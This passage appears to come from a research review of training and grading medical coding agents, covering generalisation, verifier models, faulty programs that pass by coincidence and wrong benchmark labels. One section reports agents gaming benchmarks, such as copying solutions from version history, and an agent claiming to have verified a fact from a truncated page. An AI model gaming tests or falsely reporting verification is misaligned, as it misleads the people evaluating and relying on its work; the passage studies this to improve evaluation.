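Elsewhere the test questions are new but often familiar in form. The MIMIC-III and eICU questions come from EHRSQL's templates, so the training and test sets almost certainly share many templates. MedCalc-Bench has only 55 kinds of calculation, and a model trained on a thousand examples has probably seen most of the formulas. Xu and colleagues removed test questions that shared a run of ten words or characters with the training data. This guards against copied questions but not against new questions of a familiar type.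 After SFT and DPO, the 7B model's score rose from 13% to 64% on MIMIC-III, from 16% to 67% on eICU and from 26% to 90% on MedCalc-Bench. On BioCoder, where each task requires a different function, it rose only from 22% to 35%.

With GRPO, the 14B model slightly outscored GPT-4.1, which averaged 70.15% without training on these tasks. This result is useful for hospitals that can't send records to an outside company, because they can run a 14B model on their own computers. It doesn't show that the 14B model is as capable as GPT-4.1 in general.

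Xu and colleagues also trained models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the passing trajectories, and performance rose each time. A larger collection would probably have helped further, but they had stopped at 2,137 because of computing costs. The 7B model also improved when trained on its own successful attempts, and again in each of two rounds of DPO on new ones, but by less each time. All these scores come from single runs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they need more runs to measure the uncertainty.

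### A model that predicts the verdict

A hospital has no stored answer to a new question, so an agent that makes 16 attempts at it needs another way to choose among them. Xu and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier. It reads a whole trajectory, including the code, results and error messages, and predicts whether the attempt passed. They trained it on 2,742 trajectories from GPT-4.1 mini and 2,939 from the Qwen agent, each of which the grader had labelled as a pass or fail.

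The verifier answers "YES" or "NO", and its raw scores for the two words, $l_y$ and $l_n$, give the estimated probability of a pass:

$$p = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

If "YES" scores 2 and "NO" scores 0, the estimate is 88%. The attempt with the highest estimate becomes the final answer.

The agent solved 17.0% of the tasks with one attempt each, and 45.0% at least once in 16 attempts (its pass@16). When the verifier, a small model with no access to the reference answers, picked one of the 16 attempts, its pick was correct for 41.7% of the tasks. It therefore found a passing attempt for about 93% of the tasks that had one.

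After SFT, the 7B model averaged 53.87% with one attempt, higher than the 45.0% it had reached with 16 attempts before training. If SFT had only made the model's rare successes more common, its single-attempt score should have stayed below 45.0%. The model seems to have learned from GPT-4.1 mini how to solve tasks that it had been very unlikely to solve before.

But the verifier learned to predict the grader's verdict, and the grader can be wrong. If a reference query leaves out potassium results from blood-gas machines, a verifier trained on the resulting labels learns to favor answers that leave them out too, and those choices count as correct in testing. The verifier's 93% measures agreement with the grader, so it can't reveal errors that the training labels and the test share.

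Xu and colleagues suggest using the verifier as a reward in PPO or GRPO, which would allow training on questions without reference answers. A further risk is that a verifier that picks well among an untrained agent's attempts may be much less accurate on the attempts of an agent trained for weeks to score well with it. Pan and colleagues explain that a model in training moves toward text unlike anything in its reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

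Pass@k alone can make an agent look more dependable than it is. Suppose an agent passes a question in two of four runs. Of the six possible pairs of runs, five include at least one pass, so pass@2 is 5/6, but only one consists of two passes, so pass^2 is 1/6. Qiao and colleagues averaged such figures over all the EHR-RobustGym test questions, and GPT-5.4 had a pass@4 of 82.4% and a pass^4 of 44.5%. They repeated runs only with untrained agents, so the results don't show whether training on verdicts makes an agent more consistent.

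### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Xu and colleagues kept four of MedAgentGym's datasets out of Med-Copilot's training. The next table compares the models before training and after SFT and DPO.

| Dataset and type of task | Test tasks | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR-SeqSQL, database questions | 500 | 42.20% | 43.40% | 46.40% | 42.20% |
| EHRCon, checking notes against tables | 500 | 27.20% | 23.00% | 39.20% | 40.80% |
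| MIMIC-Extract, prediction (accuracy) | 3 | 1.34% | 2.14% | 4.51% | 2.75% |
| N-PowerAI, sample sizes | 240 | 11.66% | 14.82% | 21.57% | 25.89% |
| Average | | 20.60% | 20.84% | 27.92% | 27.91% |

Training that added more than 40 points on the main datasets added almost nothing on these four. The teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 43.20% on them, so the students had copied its successful work without picking up much of its wider ability. Ignoring a trivial gain for the 7B model in prediction, both models improved only on the sample-size tasks, which are variations on about a dozen originals.

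The EHR-SeqSQL result is the most surprising, because its questions use the same MIMIC-III data, with the same 17 tables, as one of the training sets. Training raised the 7B model's score from 13% to 64% on the EHRSQL questions about that database, but only from 42% to 43% on the EHR-SeqSQL ones. Knowing where the data is stored evidently wasn't enough. The untrained model already scored about three times as high on EHR-SeqSQL as on EHRSQL, so training may have fixed a problem that mattered less on EHR-SeqSQL, perhaps with the wording or the expected form of the answer.

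Online training may have carried over better. Lanham's summary of the MedAgentGym research, *Beyond the Knowledge Limit*, reports external averages for the 14B model of 37.32% after PPO and 47.02% after GRPO. Lanham's scores for the main datasets match those Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR. If the external scores are also right, the failure to transfer applies to SFT and DPO but not to all training on verdicts. However, the external scores are second-hand, and an average doesn't show whether the model improved on all four datasets or mainly on one.

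EHR-RobustGym gives more encouraging results. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with SFT and then GRPO on 2,000 questions, about half of which couldn't be answered from the records. Without further training, the resulting model beat both the untrained model and the SFT version on all five other EHR benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 35.4% to 51.2% on TREQS and from 6.8% to 9.0% on EHR-Complex.

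The TREQS gain is about 97 more correct answers out of 613, far too many to be explained by the choice of questions. The EHR-Complex gain is 11 more out of 500, which could be chance. Even if that gain is real, the model still fails 91% of the EHR-Complex questions, so it hasn't learned to do that kind of work.

### Why did one model improve more than the other?

The training method is one likely reason. Med-Copilot got its poor external results with SFT and DPO, while the EHR-RobustGym model was also trained with GRPO. A model that copies a teacher sees the situations the teacher gets into, so it may have no example of how to recover from its own errors on an unfamiliar test. In online training such as GRPO, the model makes its own errors and earns a reward when it recovers. Lanham's figures fit this explanation, and so does GRPO beating SFT on all five of the other benchmarks. But the GRPO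 model had also trained for twice as many updates, on twice as many questions, as the SFT model it beat, so more SFT might have produced some of the same gain.

The external tests also differed in how closely they resembled the training tasks. EHR-RobustGym trains agents to answer questions from hospital tables, and all five of its external benchmarks test that same task. Med-Copilot's external tests included checking a doctor's notes for inconsistencies and calculating the size of a clinical trial, which differ from most of its training tasks. This difference makes the two averages hard to compare, but it can't explain the flat result on EHR-SeqSQL, which both teams used as an external test.

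Med-Copilot trained on three of EHR-RobustGym's five external benchmarks (TREQS and the two EHRSQL sets). The 14B Med-Copilot passed 76% of the TREQS questions after training on similar ones, against 51% for the EHR-RobustGym model, which had seen none. The models and test samples differ, but the gap suggests that training on the same kind of question as the test helps much more than training on a related kind.

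Shared data sources could also have helped. EHR-RobustGym and EHR-Complex both use MIMIC-IV. TREQS, EHR-SeqSQL and half of EHRSQL use its predecessor, MIMIC-III, from the same hospital. Only the eICU questions use records from elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues also based some of their tasks on 35 question templates from EHRSQL, so the model had seen some of the same clinical requests in training. They say that their tasks reflect the coding habits and patients of a single hospital system, and that wider use needs more testing.

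Still, sharing a database doesn't seem to be the main cause. The model gained only 2.2 points on EHR-Complex, which has the same records as EHR-RobustGym. Med-Copilot gained about 1 point or lost 4 on EHR-SeqSQL, despite having trained on the same records. The gain was nearly 16 points on TREQS, which uses an older database with different table names. Qiao and colleagues had also renamed the MIMIC-IV tables and columns to discourage models from relying on memory. The similarity of the questions and the form of the answers probably matter more than whether the patient records are the same.

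A result from within EHR-RobustGym supports this. Qiao and colleagues generated their questions with 51 small programs and reserved six for testing. On answerable questions from those six, Qwen3-14B rose from 20.2% to 68.1% after SFT and GRPO. Most of what the model had learned carried over to questions that needed queries with a new structure, though the database, the tools and the required answer format were all familiar.

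The EHR-RobustGym training results come from one run per method, and the best method varied by model. GRPO did best on the answerable questions for the 4B and 8B Qwen models, while PPO did best for the 14B model. Llama-3.1-8B did worse after PPO than after SFT alone. A second run could change some of these rankings, so the external results for one GRPO-trained model are weak evidence for general claims about GRPO.

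### Effects on other abilities

Training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. Qiao and colleagues tested five models on eight general and medical benchmarks before and after training, and four had a higher average afterwards. The exception was Qwen3-4B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.9% to 40.2% after SFT and to 33.7% after GRPO. The grader accepts answers only in a strict format, so the drop may be due more to formatting errors than to worse mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same test rose from 34.0% to 55.1%, also a large change given that the model was trained on database queries.

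Qwen3-14B scored 27.8% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, before training and 27.7% after GRPO. This is weak evidence that its medical knowledge stayed the same, because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options and didn't let it reason first, so it measured the model's knowledge poorly and could easily have missed a gain or a loss.

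## Can a wrong program produce the right answer?

A grader that compares outputs will pass a faulty program if the fault doesn't change the result on the data tested. This is called a coincidental pass. It can happen simply because the database has no patients whom the fault would affect, even if the agent didn't guess or cheat.

### Two queries with the same result

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients had a potassium result above 5.5 during their last stay. This invented table lists the highest potassium result from each stay and numbers each patient's stays in order:

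| patient | stay | peak |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 107 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 212 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 305 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 305 | 2 | 4.2 |

The correct query looks only at each patient's last stay:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient)
FROM stays AS s
WHERE peak > 5.5
  AND stay = (SELECT MAX(stay) FROM stays
              WHERE patient = s.patient);
```

It counts patients 107 and 212 and returns 2. An agent that overlooks the words "last stay" might write this instead:

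```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient)
FROM stays
WHERE peak > 5.5;
```

This query searches every stay, but it also returns 2, so it passes. Now add a patient whose potassium was high in the first stay and normal in the second:

| patient | stay | peak |
|---|---|---|
| 418 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 418 | 2 | 4.3 |

The correct query still returns 2, while the faulty one returns 3. Their answers differ only when a patient had a high result in an earlier stay but not in the last one, and the first table has no such patient. Repeating the attempt on the first table wouldn't expose the fault, because the faulty query returns 2 there every time. An agent that always makes this mistake would have a perfect pass^k on the question.

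A larger database is more likely to expose the fault. Suppose that 1% of patients have the same pattern as patient 418. A random group of five patients would include no such patient 95% of the time, but a group of 300 would include none only 5% of the time. A question about a single patient would fail to expose the fault 99% of the time. Single-patient questions are common in medical benchmarks, and they are the only kind in FHIR-AgentBench.

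### Testing on more than one database

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database:

$$q_1(D) = q_2(D) \quad \text{for every database } D$$

A match on the test database shows that two queries return the same result for only one $D$. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries, so Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) compared query results on many databases in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*.

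They first made small changes to each reference query, such as replacing a number, swapping ">" for "≥" or deleting a condition. The faulty potassium query is one such variant, since it lacks a condition. Each reference query had 94 variants on average. The researchers then generated 1,000 random databases for each table layout, including values at or near the numbers in the reference queries. They kept a database only if the reference query and a variant returned different results on it but the same results on every database already kept. This left about 42 databases per question.

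They used these databases to recheck 21 systems on Spider, a general test of SQL writing. Grading on the original databases alone had inflated accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points. For a system that passes 65% of the questions, that is a tenth of its passes. The inflation was 3.6 points on the easiest questions and 11.0 on the hardest, probably because longer queries have more conditions that the data may never test.

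The full set of databases took 75 minutes to run, compared with 1.2 minutes for the originals. But a single random database built in the same way gave the same outcomes for all 21 systems, which makes the method fast enough for training. Zhong and colleagues still recommend the full set for evaluation.

Testing on random databases can also reject correct queries. A generated hospital record might show a patient leaving before arriving, and a query that is right for every real patient could fail on it. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem with basketball results, where a random database may list the team that scored fewer points as the winner.

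### Searching for a counterexample

Newer tools search directly for a database on which two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) turns both queries into a logical formula that has a solution only if the queries differ on some small database. A standard solver then looks for a solution. For example, if one query requires `id > 1` and the other `id > 2`, the solver can return a table with a single row whose id is 2.

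SpotIt starts with a limit of one row per table and raises it to as many as five. With one row, it couldn't distinguish the two potassium queries, because a patient's only stay is also the last. With two rows it could, since patient 418's stays are enough to show the difference. Consistent with this, the researchers found that raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added few.

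SpotIt was also used to check ten leading systems on BIRD, another general SQL test, with 1,533 questions. The top system's score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, and it dropped from first place to fourth, because SpotIt found that 207 of its passing queries gave different results from the reference queries on some other database. A successful search took less than four seconds on average.

Most of those 207 passes probably did not come from an error in the system's query. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a sample of 50 and attributed only 26% to the system's query. More often the reference query was wrong, and in 10% the question was ambiguous. One such question asked how many male patients with Behçet's disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, had not stayed in the hospital. Both queries returned 2, but one counted examinations and the other counted patients.

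If the 26% holds for all 207 queries, coincidental passes added about 3.5 points to the system's score. With a sample of 50, the true figure could be from about 2 to 5 points. That is much less than the 13.5-point drop, but enough to change the order of closely ranked systems.

SpotIt can't rule out differences that appear only in larger databases, and it passes queries it can't translate. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) points out that using a solver doesn't turn a finite number of tests into a general guarantee. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) presents a stronger method, in which the queries are equivalent if a formula has no solution. Such a guarantee can cover only part of SQL because query equivalence is undecidable in general.

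These checkers are hard to apply to medical agents, which often write Python over several turns, but rerunning an agent's final program on altered data works in any language. *SQLoom* (2026) describes altering a database for this purpose by duplicating some rows, moving values to the edge of a condition, and adding linked records. It keeps the new database only if it follows the original's rules and the two queries return different results on it. For the potassium question, useful changes would include an extra stay and a result of exactly 5.5. Tests of medical agents could use matched patient charts in the same way.

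### Lucky answers in medical tests

FHIR-AgentBench offers some direct evidence, because Lee and colleagues recorded which resources each question required and which ones the agent retrieved. On questions about drugs, one simple agent, limited to a single retrieval step, found none of the resources it needed (a recall of zero), yet 5.0% of its answers passed. A version that could also run code had zero recall too, and 10.0% of its answers passed. Lee and colleagues explain that an agent answers even when it has found nothing relevant, and may be right by chance, especially on yes/no questions.

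These figures are uncertain. In Lee and colleagues' manual check of the language-model grader, it had passed 8 of the 168 answers that people judged wrong (4.8%). The grader's mistakes alone could therefore explain the first agent's 5.0%, though probably not the second agent's 10.0%. Lee and colleagues also report that about 16% of the resources retrieved for these questions were relevant, which is inconsistent with zero recall. The two measures may have counted linked drug records differently.

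One of the benchmark's failed attempts shows how a wrong program can pass by coincidence. An agent had to count how often a patient's record mentioned ostomy output (waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening). It searched the procedures, but the hospital files these measurements under observations. The agent found nothing and answered 0, when the correct answer was 68. The same search would have passed for any patient with no recorded ostomy output.

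Another agent was asked how many times a patient had come to the hospital in the past year. It counted an outpatient visit and answered 2 instead of 1, but the same program would have given the right answer for any patient without outpatient visits. In both cases, whether the grader caught the fault depended on the patient. About 24% of FHIR-AgentBench's questions have an empty answer, so an agent that searches in the wrong place and finds nothing has many chances to pass.

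Questions limited to a time window carry the same risk. Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, tested agents on 600 tasks based on patients' laboratory results and scored the answers by exact match. They warn that an agent can filter the dates incorrectly and still retrieve the right value. For instance, if a patient's only potassium result is from this morning, an agent that ignores the words "in the last 24 hours" will find it anyway. They didn't measure how often this happened.

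The choice of patients can raise or lower the risk that a wrong program produces the right answer. Some of the retrieval tasks use patients with no more than three measurements, so a faulty filter has few wrong values to pick up. Others use measurements from 23 to 25 hours earlier, which can expose a time limit that is slightly off. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, solved every retrieval task once the prompt told them to sort by date, but scored only 28% and 64% on 24-hour averages. An average is harder to get right by luck, because one wrongly included result will usually change it. It is also harder to calculate, so the lower scores don't show how much luck contributed to the retrieval scores.

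### Grading a calculation step by step

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looked for faulty reasoning behind correct answers in MedCalc-Bench, the set of clinical calculations described earlier. The researchers removed 108 faulty or outdated cases, leaving 940. A language model then judged the formula, the values taken from the patient's note, the arithmetic and the final answer, and an attempt passed only if all four were correct. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the original check to 43.6% under the new one. If both figures cover the same 940 cases, roughly 180 answers passed the old check but failed the new one.

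Some of those answers may have failed the new check only because its margin is tighter, rather than because of a faulty method. The original check allows equations a 5% margin, while the new one requires agreement to up to two decimal places.

The judge can also be wrong. On 46 cases, it agreed with medical experts on 90% of the formulas but only 78% of the extracted values, while the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time on both. The choice of judge can also matter a great deal. In a separate experiment with calculations done without code, one judge accepted 76.5% of the calculations that followed correct earlier steps, while another accepted 96.4%. The 19-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o was right by coincidence.

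One case shows how a wrong formula can pass. High blood sugar lowers the sodium reading, so doctors calculate a corrected value. The patient had a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, and the question named the formula to use:

$$127 + 0.024 \times (527 - 100) = 137.2$$

The model remembered the wrong coefficient and forgot to subtract 100:

$$127 + 0.016 \times 527 = 135.4$$

The original check accepted any answer from 130.4 to 144.1, so this one passed. The tighter margin would have rejected it even if no one checked the steps.

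Testing more patients would hardly help if the 5% margin stayed in place. At this sodium level, the wrong formula stays within 5% of the right one until glucose reaches about 1,270 mg/dL, more than twice this patient's already dangerous level. That threshold is similar at other sodium levels, so a program with this formula would pass for almost every patient.

Running code doesn't correct a wrong formula, because Python calculates whatever formula it is given. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write code for its calculations, its arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 91, but its formula errors rose slightly, from 757 to 776. Giving the model the correct formulas cut its formula errors to 211, even without code.

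Many other clinical calculations add up points for a patient's risk factors. MedCalc-Bench requires an exact match for these scores, according to *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026). But the totals are small whole numbers, so an agent that misses one risk factor and wrongly adds another can still get the right total.

### How likely is a passing program to be sound?

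The chance that a passing program is sound depends partly on the share of all programs that are sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every sound program passes and 10% of faulty ones pass by luck. If a strong model writes 1,000 programs and 800 are sound, those 800 pass along with 20 of the 200 faulty ones. A passing program is then sound in 800 of 820 cases, or about 98%.

Now suppose a weak model writes 100 sound programs and 900 faulty ones. All 100 sound programs pass, but so do 90 of the faulty ones. Only 100 of the 190 passing programs, or 53%, are sound, even though the test is the same.

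This is an application of Bayes' rule. If $s$ is the share of programs that are sound and $c$ is the chance that a faulty program passes, then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s}{s + c\,(1 - s)}$$

The next table gives the results for several invented values:

| Programs that are sound | 1% of faulty ones pass | 10% pass | 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | more than 99% | 98% | 89% |
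| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% |

The last column shows roughly what to expect from yes/no questions if a faulty program gives the right answer half the time. The formula assumes that sound programs always pass, but they can fail when a reference answer is faulty.

Coincidental passes are therefore a bigger problem early in training, when few of a model's programs are sound. Supervised fine-tuning raised a 7B model's pass rate on MIMIC-III questions from 13% to 58%. If 10% of faulty programs passed by luck (again an invented figure), only about 26% of the model's passes before training would have come from sound programs, compared with 92% afterwards. If the luck rate were 5%, the figures would be 65% and 96%. GRPO gives a lucky pass as much credit as it would give a sound one in its place, which is another reason to start with supervised fine-tuning.

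Allowing more attempts also makes it more likely that a faulty program will pass by chance. Suppose a model writes a different faulty program each time, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. The model would pass at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time without ever writing a sound program. A high pass@16 can therefore be misleading, and a training set built from the first passing program for each question can include faulty ones.

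### Unearned passes outside medicine

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing trajectories from five non-medical benchmarks, mainly of software engineering and tool use. They used language models to look for passes that the agent hadn't earned, and to separate those that involved deliberate exploitation from the rest.

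The agents passed 3,391 tasks, counting each task once per model. In 196 of these (5.8%), the judges found deliberate exploitation, such as copying the solution from a project's version history. Another 117 (3.5%) were unearned but lacked clear evidence of intent, which makes them closer to coincidental passes. In one of the 117, an agent opened a web page that returned only the opening words of an article. It then said it had verified an artwork's place in the article's list, and passed.

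On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, these less deliberate cases made up 29 of GPT-5.1 Codex's 104 passed tasks but only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 96. The test conditions weren't identical, so differences between the models may not explain the whole gap. Luo and colleagues also had the judges treat a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it, so the audit could have missed faults that were hard to see in the trajectory.

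### When does coincidence become rare?

A wrong program should rarely pass by luck if the outputs are specific and there are many test cases. A guess at a yes/no question is right about half the time, but a guess at an exact time or a list of seven drugs almost never is. Testing on several patients helps even more. If a faulty program has a 10% chance of passing for each of five patients, and the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing for all five.

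This argument works when the same program runs on many patients, including some for whom its fault changes the result. Medical benchmarks may have thousands of questions, but each program usually has to match only one stored answer. A count over thousands of patients is still a fairly demanding test, because one patient like 418 can change the total.

Adding patients to the test data won't expose a fault if they all share the feature that hides it. EHRSQL's altered databases have no admissions before 2100, so a query that leaves out the condition "since 2100" still returns the right answer for every patient. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that omits a required salary limit but passes because everyone in the test data earns more than the limit.

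Asking for a specific output makes a correct guess unlikely, but it doesn't catch a fault that leaves the output unchanged. For example, a question might ask for the exact time of a patient's highest potassium result during their last stay. That time is hard to guess, but if the patient has had only one stay, a program that wrongly searches every stay will still return it.

Lucky right answers tend not to change how models rank on a whole benchmark. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the original databases with their larger set, only about 1 in 100 pairs of systems changed order, though on the hardest questions about 9 in 100 did.

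During training, a program with a given fault may return the right answer for one patient and the wrong answer for another, so a model that sees the same kind of question about many patients can learn to avoid the fault. How quickly it learns depends on how often the fault changes the answer. If only 1% of patients are like patient 418, a program that ignores the words "last stay" earns the full reward on 99 out of 100 single-patient questions, so the correct program earns only slightly more on average.

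## What happens when the reference answer is wrong?

If the reference answer is wrong, the check rejects correct programs and accepts any program that makes the same mistake. Testing on more patients may not help, because their stored answers can contain the same mistake. The best-documented medical case is MedCalc-Bench, the set of clinical calculations described earlier.

### How MedCalc-Bench got its answers

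MedCalc-Bench has 11,100 questions, 10,053 for training and 1,047 for testing. Having doctors answer them all would have been slow and expensive, so Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, used language models for much of the reading. They chose 55 popular calculators from MDCalc, a website that many doctors use, and gathered more than 180,000 public patient notes, mostly from published case reports. They then produced the answers in three stages:

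1. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators by checking whether each patient met the conditions for using them.
2. GPT-4 extracted the values that each calculator needed, such as the patient's age and creatinine.
3. A script for each calculator turned those values into a score.

Medical professionals checked and corrected the extracted values for the test questions. Twenty-one of the calculators had no suitable notes, so clinicians wrote some and the researchers generated others from templates.

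The paper's appendix includes a first-stage sample that shows the kind of errors the reviewers faced. The patient was a young man with jaundice and a bilirubin of 7.93 mg/dL. The model reported his bilirubin as "0.34 centimeters", which was the thickness of his gallbladder wall. It also reported a systolic blood pressure of 110, but the note mentions no blood pressure, and 110 was his heart rate. The researchers used these values only to shortlist notes, so the mistakes may never have reached a stored answer.

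### How mistakes reached the stored answers

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) found that other mistakes from each of the three stages had still led to wrong answers in the test set.

One matching error involved a woman with masses in her liver and a blood glucose of 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The question asked for the sodium correction described earlier, which is meant for patients with high glucose. The script applied it anyway:

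$$141 + 0.024 \times (33 - 100) = 139.4$$

The arithmetic is right, but the result is meaningless because her glucose was low. A doctor would decline to do the calculation.

An extraction error affected a man whose blood was severely acidic, with a pH of 6.95. The question asked for his albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors find the cause of such acidity. The note gives no albumin level. The stored data list it as 17.1 g/dL, which is physiologically impossible but matches his haemoglobin. The script then calculated

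$$136 - 101 - 5 + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75$$

from his sodium, chloride, bicarbonate and supposed albumin. Without the albumin term the gap is 30, which is very high and fits his condition. An agent that notices the missing albumin fails this question, and an agent that mistakes haemoglobin for albumin passes.

The scripts also had errors. Ye and colleagues found one that double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. In 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 scripts with clinical sources, partly using language models, and reported more than 20 errors. For example, the 2022 US guideline converts a fentanyl patch that releases 50 micrograms an hour to 120 mg of morphine a day by multiplying by 2.4. One script multiplied by 0.13, which gives 6.5 mg.

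Some of the listed errors are debatable. For example, one correction replaces MELD-Na, a score for severe liver disease, with a newer version, MELD 3.0, but the old script may have correctly calculated the score the question named.

### A misspelt field

One of the clearest faults was a single missing letter in the script for the Charlson comorbidity index. This index adds points for a patient's age and chronic diseases to estimate the risk of death. Suppose an invented patient is 64 and has heart failure and severe liver disease:

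| Item | Correct points | Points from the faulty script |
|---|---|---|
| Age 60–69 | 2 | 2 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 1 |
| Severe liver disease | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **3** |

A simplified version of the faulty code looks like this:

```
severity = patient.get("liver_diease", "none")
score = score + liver_points[severity]
```

The patient's data has a field called `liver_disease`, but the script looks for `liver_diease`. It finds nothing, falls back on "none" and adds 0 points. Python gives no error because the script allows missing fields.

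The stored answer is therefore 3. MedCalc-Bench requires an exact match for scores of this kind, so it rejects a correct program, which returns 6, and accepts one that ignores liver disease and returns 3.

Using this label as a training reward trains the model to make the same mistake. Suppose a model makes four attempts, and three count the liver disease while one overlooks it. Under GRPO, the training method explained earlier, the attempt that overlooks it gets an advantage of 1.5 and each correct one gets −0.5. Training on patients without liver disease doesn't fix this, because both kinds of program give the right answer for them. In the earlier example of potassium results from a patient's last stay, adding patients like number 418 exposed the faulty query, but here adding patients with liver disease gives the faulty program more rewards.

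The effect on the benchmark's overall score must be small, because Khandekar and colleagues aimed for at most 20 test notes per calculator, and only some of the Charlson patients would have liver disease. A user who looked only at the total would be unlikely to notice the fault.

### How many of the labels are wrong?

Ye and colleagues at Stanford set out to estimate the error rate for the whole test set. Physicians' time was scarce, so they used language models for the first two phases of the audit and reserved the physicians for disputed cases.

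In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each stored answer along with the note, the extracted values and the scoring rules, and could search the web for the correct formula. The researchers ran it five times per question and flagged an answer if at least four runs found a problem with it. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%), across 40 calculators. A physician checked seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.

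In the second phase, other Gemini agents worked out the answers from scratch. They saw only the note and the question, could search the web and run Python, and could answer "unknown". The researchers accepted a new label when at least four of five runs agreed, or when three agreed and another came close. This gave them labels for 887 questions. Of these labels, 220 differed from the originals by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown".

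These 286 disputed labels make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the original labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute. They say "at least" because they count the labels for the other 160 questions, on which the runs didn't agree, as correct.

In the third phase, three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed questions, in most cases without seeing either label. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 of the 50 questions (74%), while the original labels matched on 10 (20%).

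The 20% is not the accuracy of the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose these cases for their large disagreements. Suppose that the 50 are typical of all 286 disputed questions, and that every undisputed label is right. The original labels would then be correct for about 78% of the test set:

$$\frac{761 + 0.20 \times 286}{1{,}047} \approx 0.78$$

On those assumptions, about 22% of the labels are wrong. This is somewhat less than 27% because the physicians sided with the original label in some disputes, but errors among the 160 undecided questions could easily raise the share to 27%. The comparison was also lenient toward both sets of labels. For whole-number scores below 20, it counted a label within one point of the physician's answer as agreeing, whereas MedCalc-Bench's own grader requires an exact match.

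The new labels still disagreed with the physicians on 13 of the 50 questions. One reason is that many notes cover weeks or months of illness, and the question doesn't say whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Guidelines also change. Older US guidance multiplied high doses of methadone by 12 to get the morphine equivalent, while the current factor is 4.7, so 80 mg a day converts to 960 mg under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some US states appear to use the older rule, so either answer is defensible, but an agent can match only one.

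Only one physician reviewed each case, so the audit can't show how often two physicians would disagree. Some of the 13 mismatches may be due to physician error.

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 questions. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against corrected labels. Some of that increase could reflect language models agreeing with one another, because Gemini produced most of the new labels and the researchers kept only questions on which its runs agreed.

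### Training on the wrong labels

In a controlled experiment, Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, in the same order and with the same settings. The only difference was that one copy's rewards were based on the original labels and the other's on the recomputed ones.

The models reasoned in words and didn't run code. But the reward was much like the one for a code-writing agent, since 90% of it depended on whether the final answer matched the label. The other 10% was for using the right format.

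| Test set | Source of the correct answers | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed questions | Physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 questions | Recomputed labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' questions before training, so even the original labels raised the score, though the recomputed labels raised it about twice as much.

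The first row is the fairer test because physicians supplied the answers. In the second, the answers came from the same process that produced one model's rewards, which gives that model an advantage. But the first row covers only 50 questions, chosen because the two sets of labels disagreed, so it exaggerates the effect on a typical question. The 13.5-point gap is about seven questions. Ye and colleagues' 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is too narrow to include the uncertainty from testing so few cases.

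Learning when to answer "unknown" could explain much of the nine-point gap in the second row. The original labels were never "unknown", so a model trained on them never earned the main reward for giving that answer. The recomputed label is "unknown" for 7.4% of the 887 questions, and a model that always gives a number would fail all of these.

The advantage nearly disappeared on other tests. The model trained on recomputed labels led by only 0.2 to 1.9 points on the medical exam questions in MedQA and on two later versions of MedCalc-Bench. Ye and colleagues suggest that a small model has limited capacity to transfer what it learns. The explanation about "unknown" answers would also fit if few questions on those tests call for that answer.

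Training on labels with so many errors did little damage, probably because many of the wrong answers are hard to reproduce. If a model makes eight attempts at the anion-gap question and none returns −2.75, they all get the same score for the answer, so that score gives GRPO no training signal. The question is wasted, but it doesn't teach the model to confuse haemoglobin with albumin. A misspelt field probably does more harm per question, because a model can reach the stored answer through a common oversight.

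The experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Ye and colleagues repeated it with nine combinations of training settings, and the recomputed labels gave better results every time. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced all of those labels. If it consistently misreads a scoring rule, five runs will produce the same wrong answer, and voting won't correct it.

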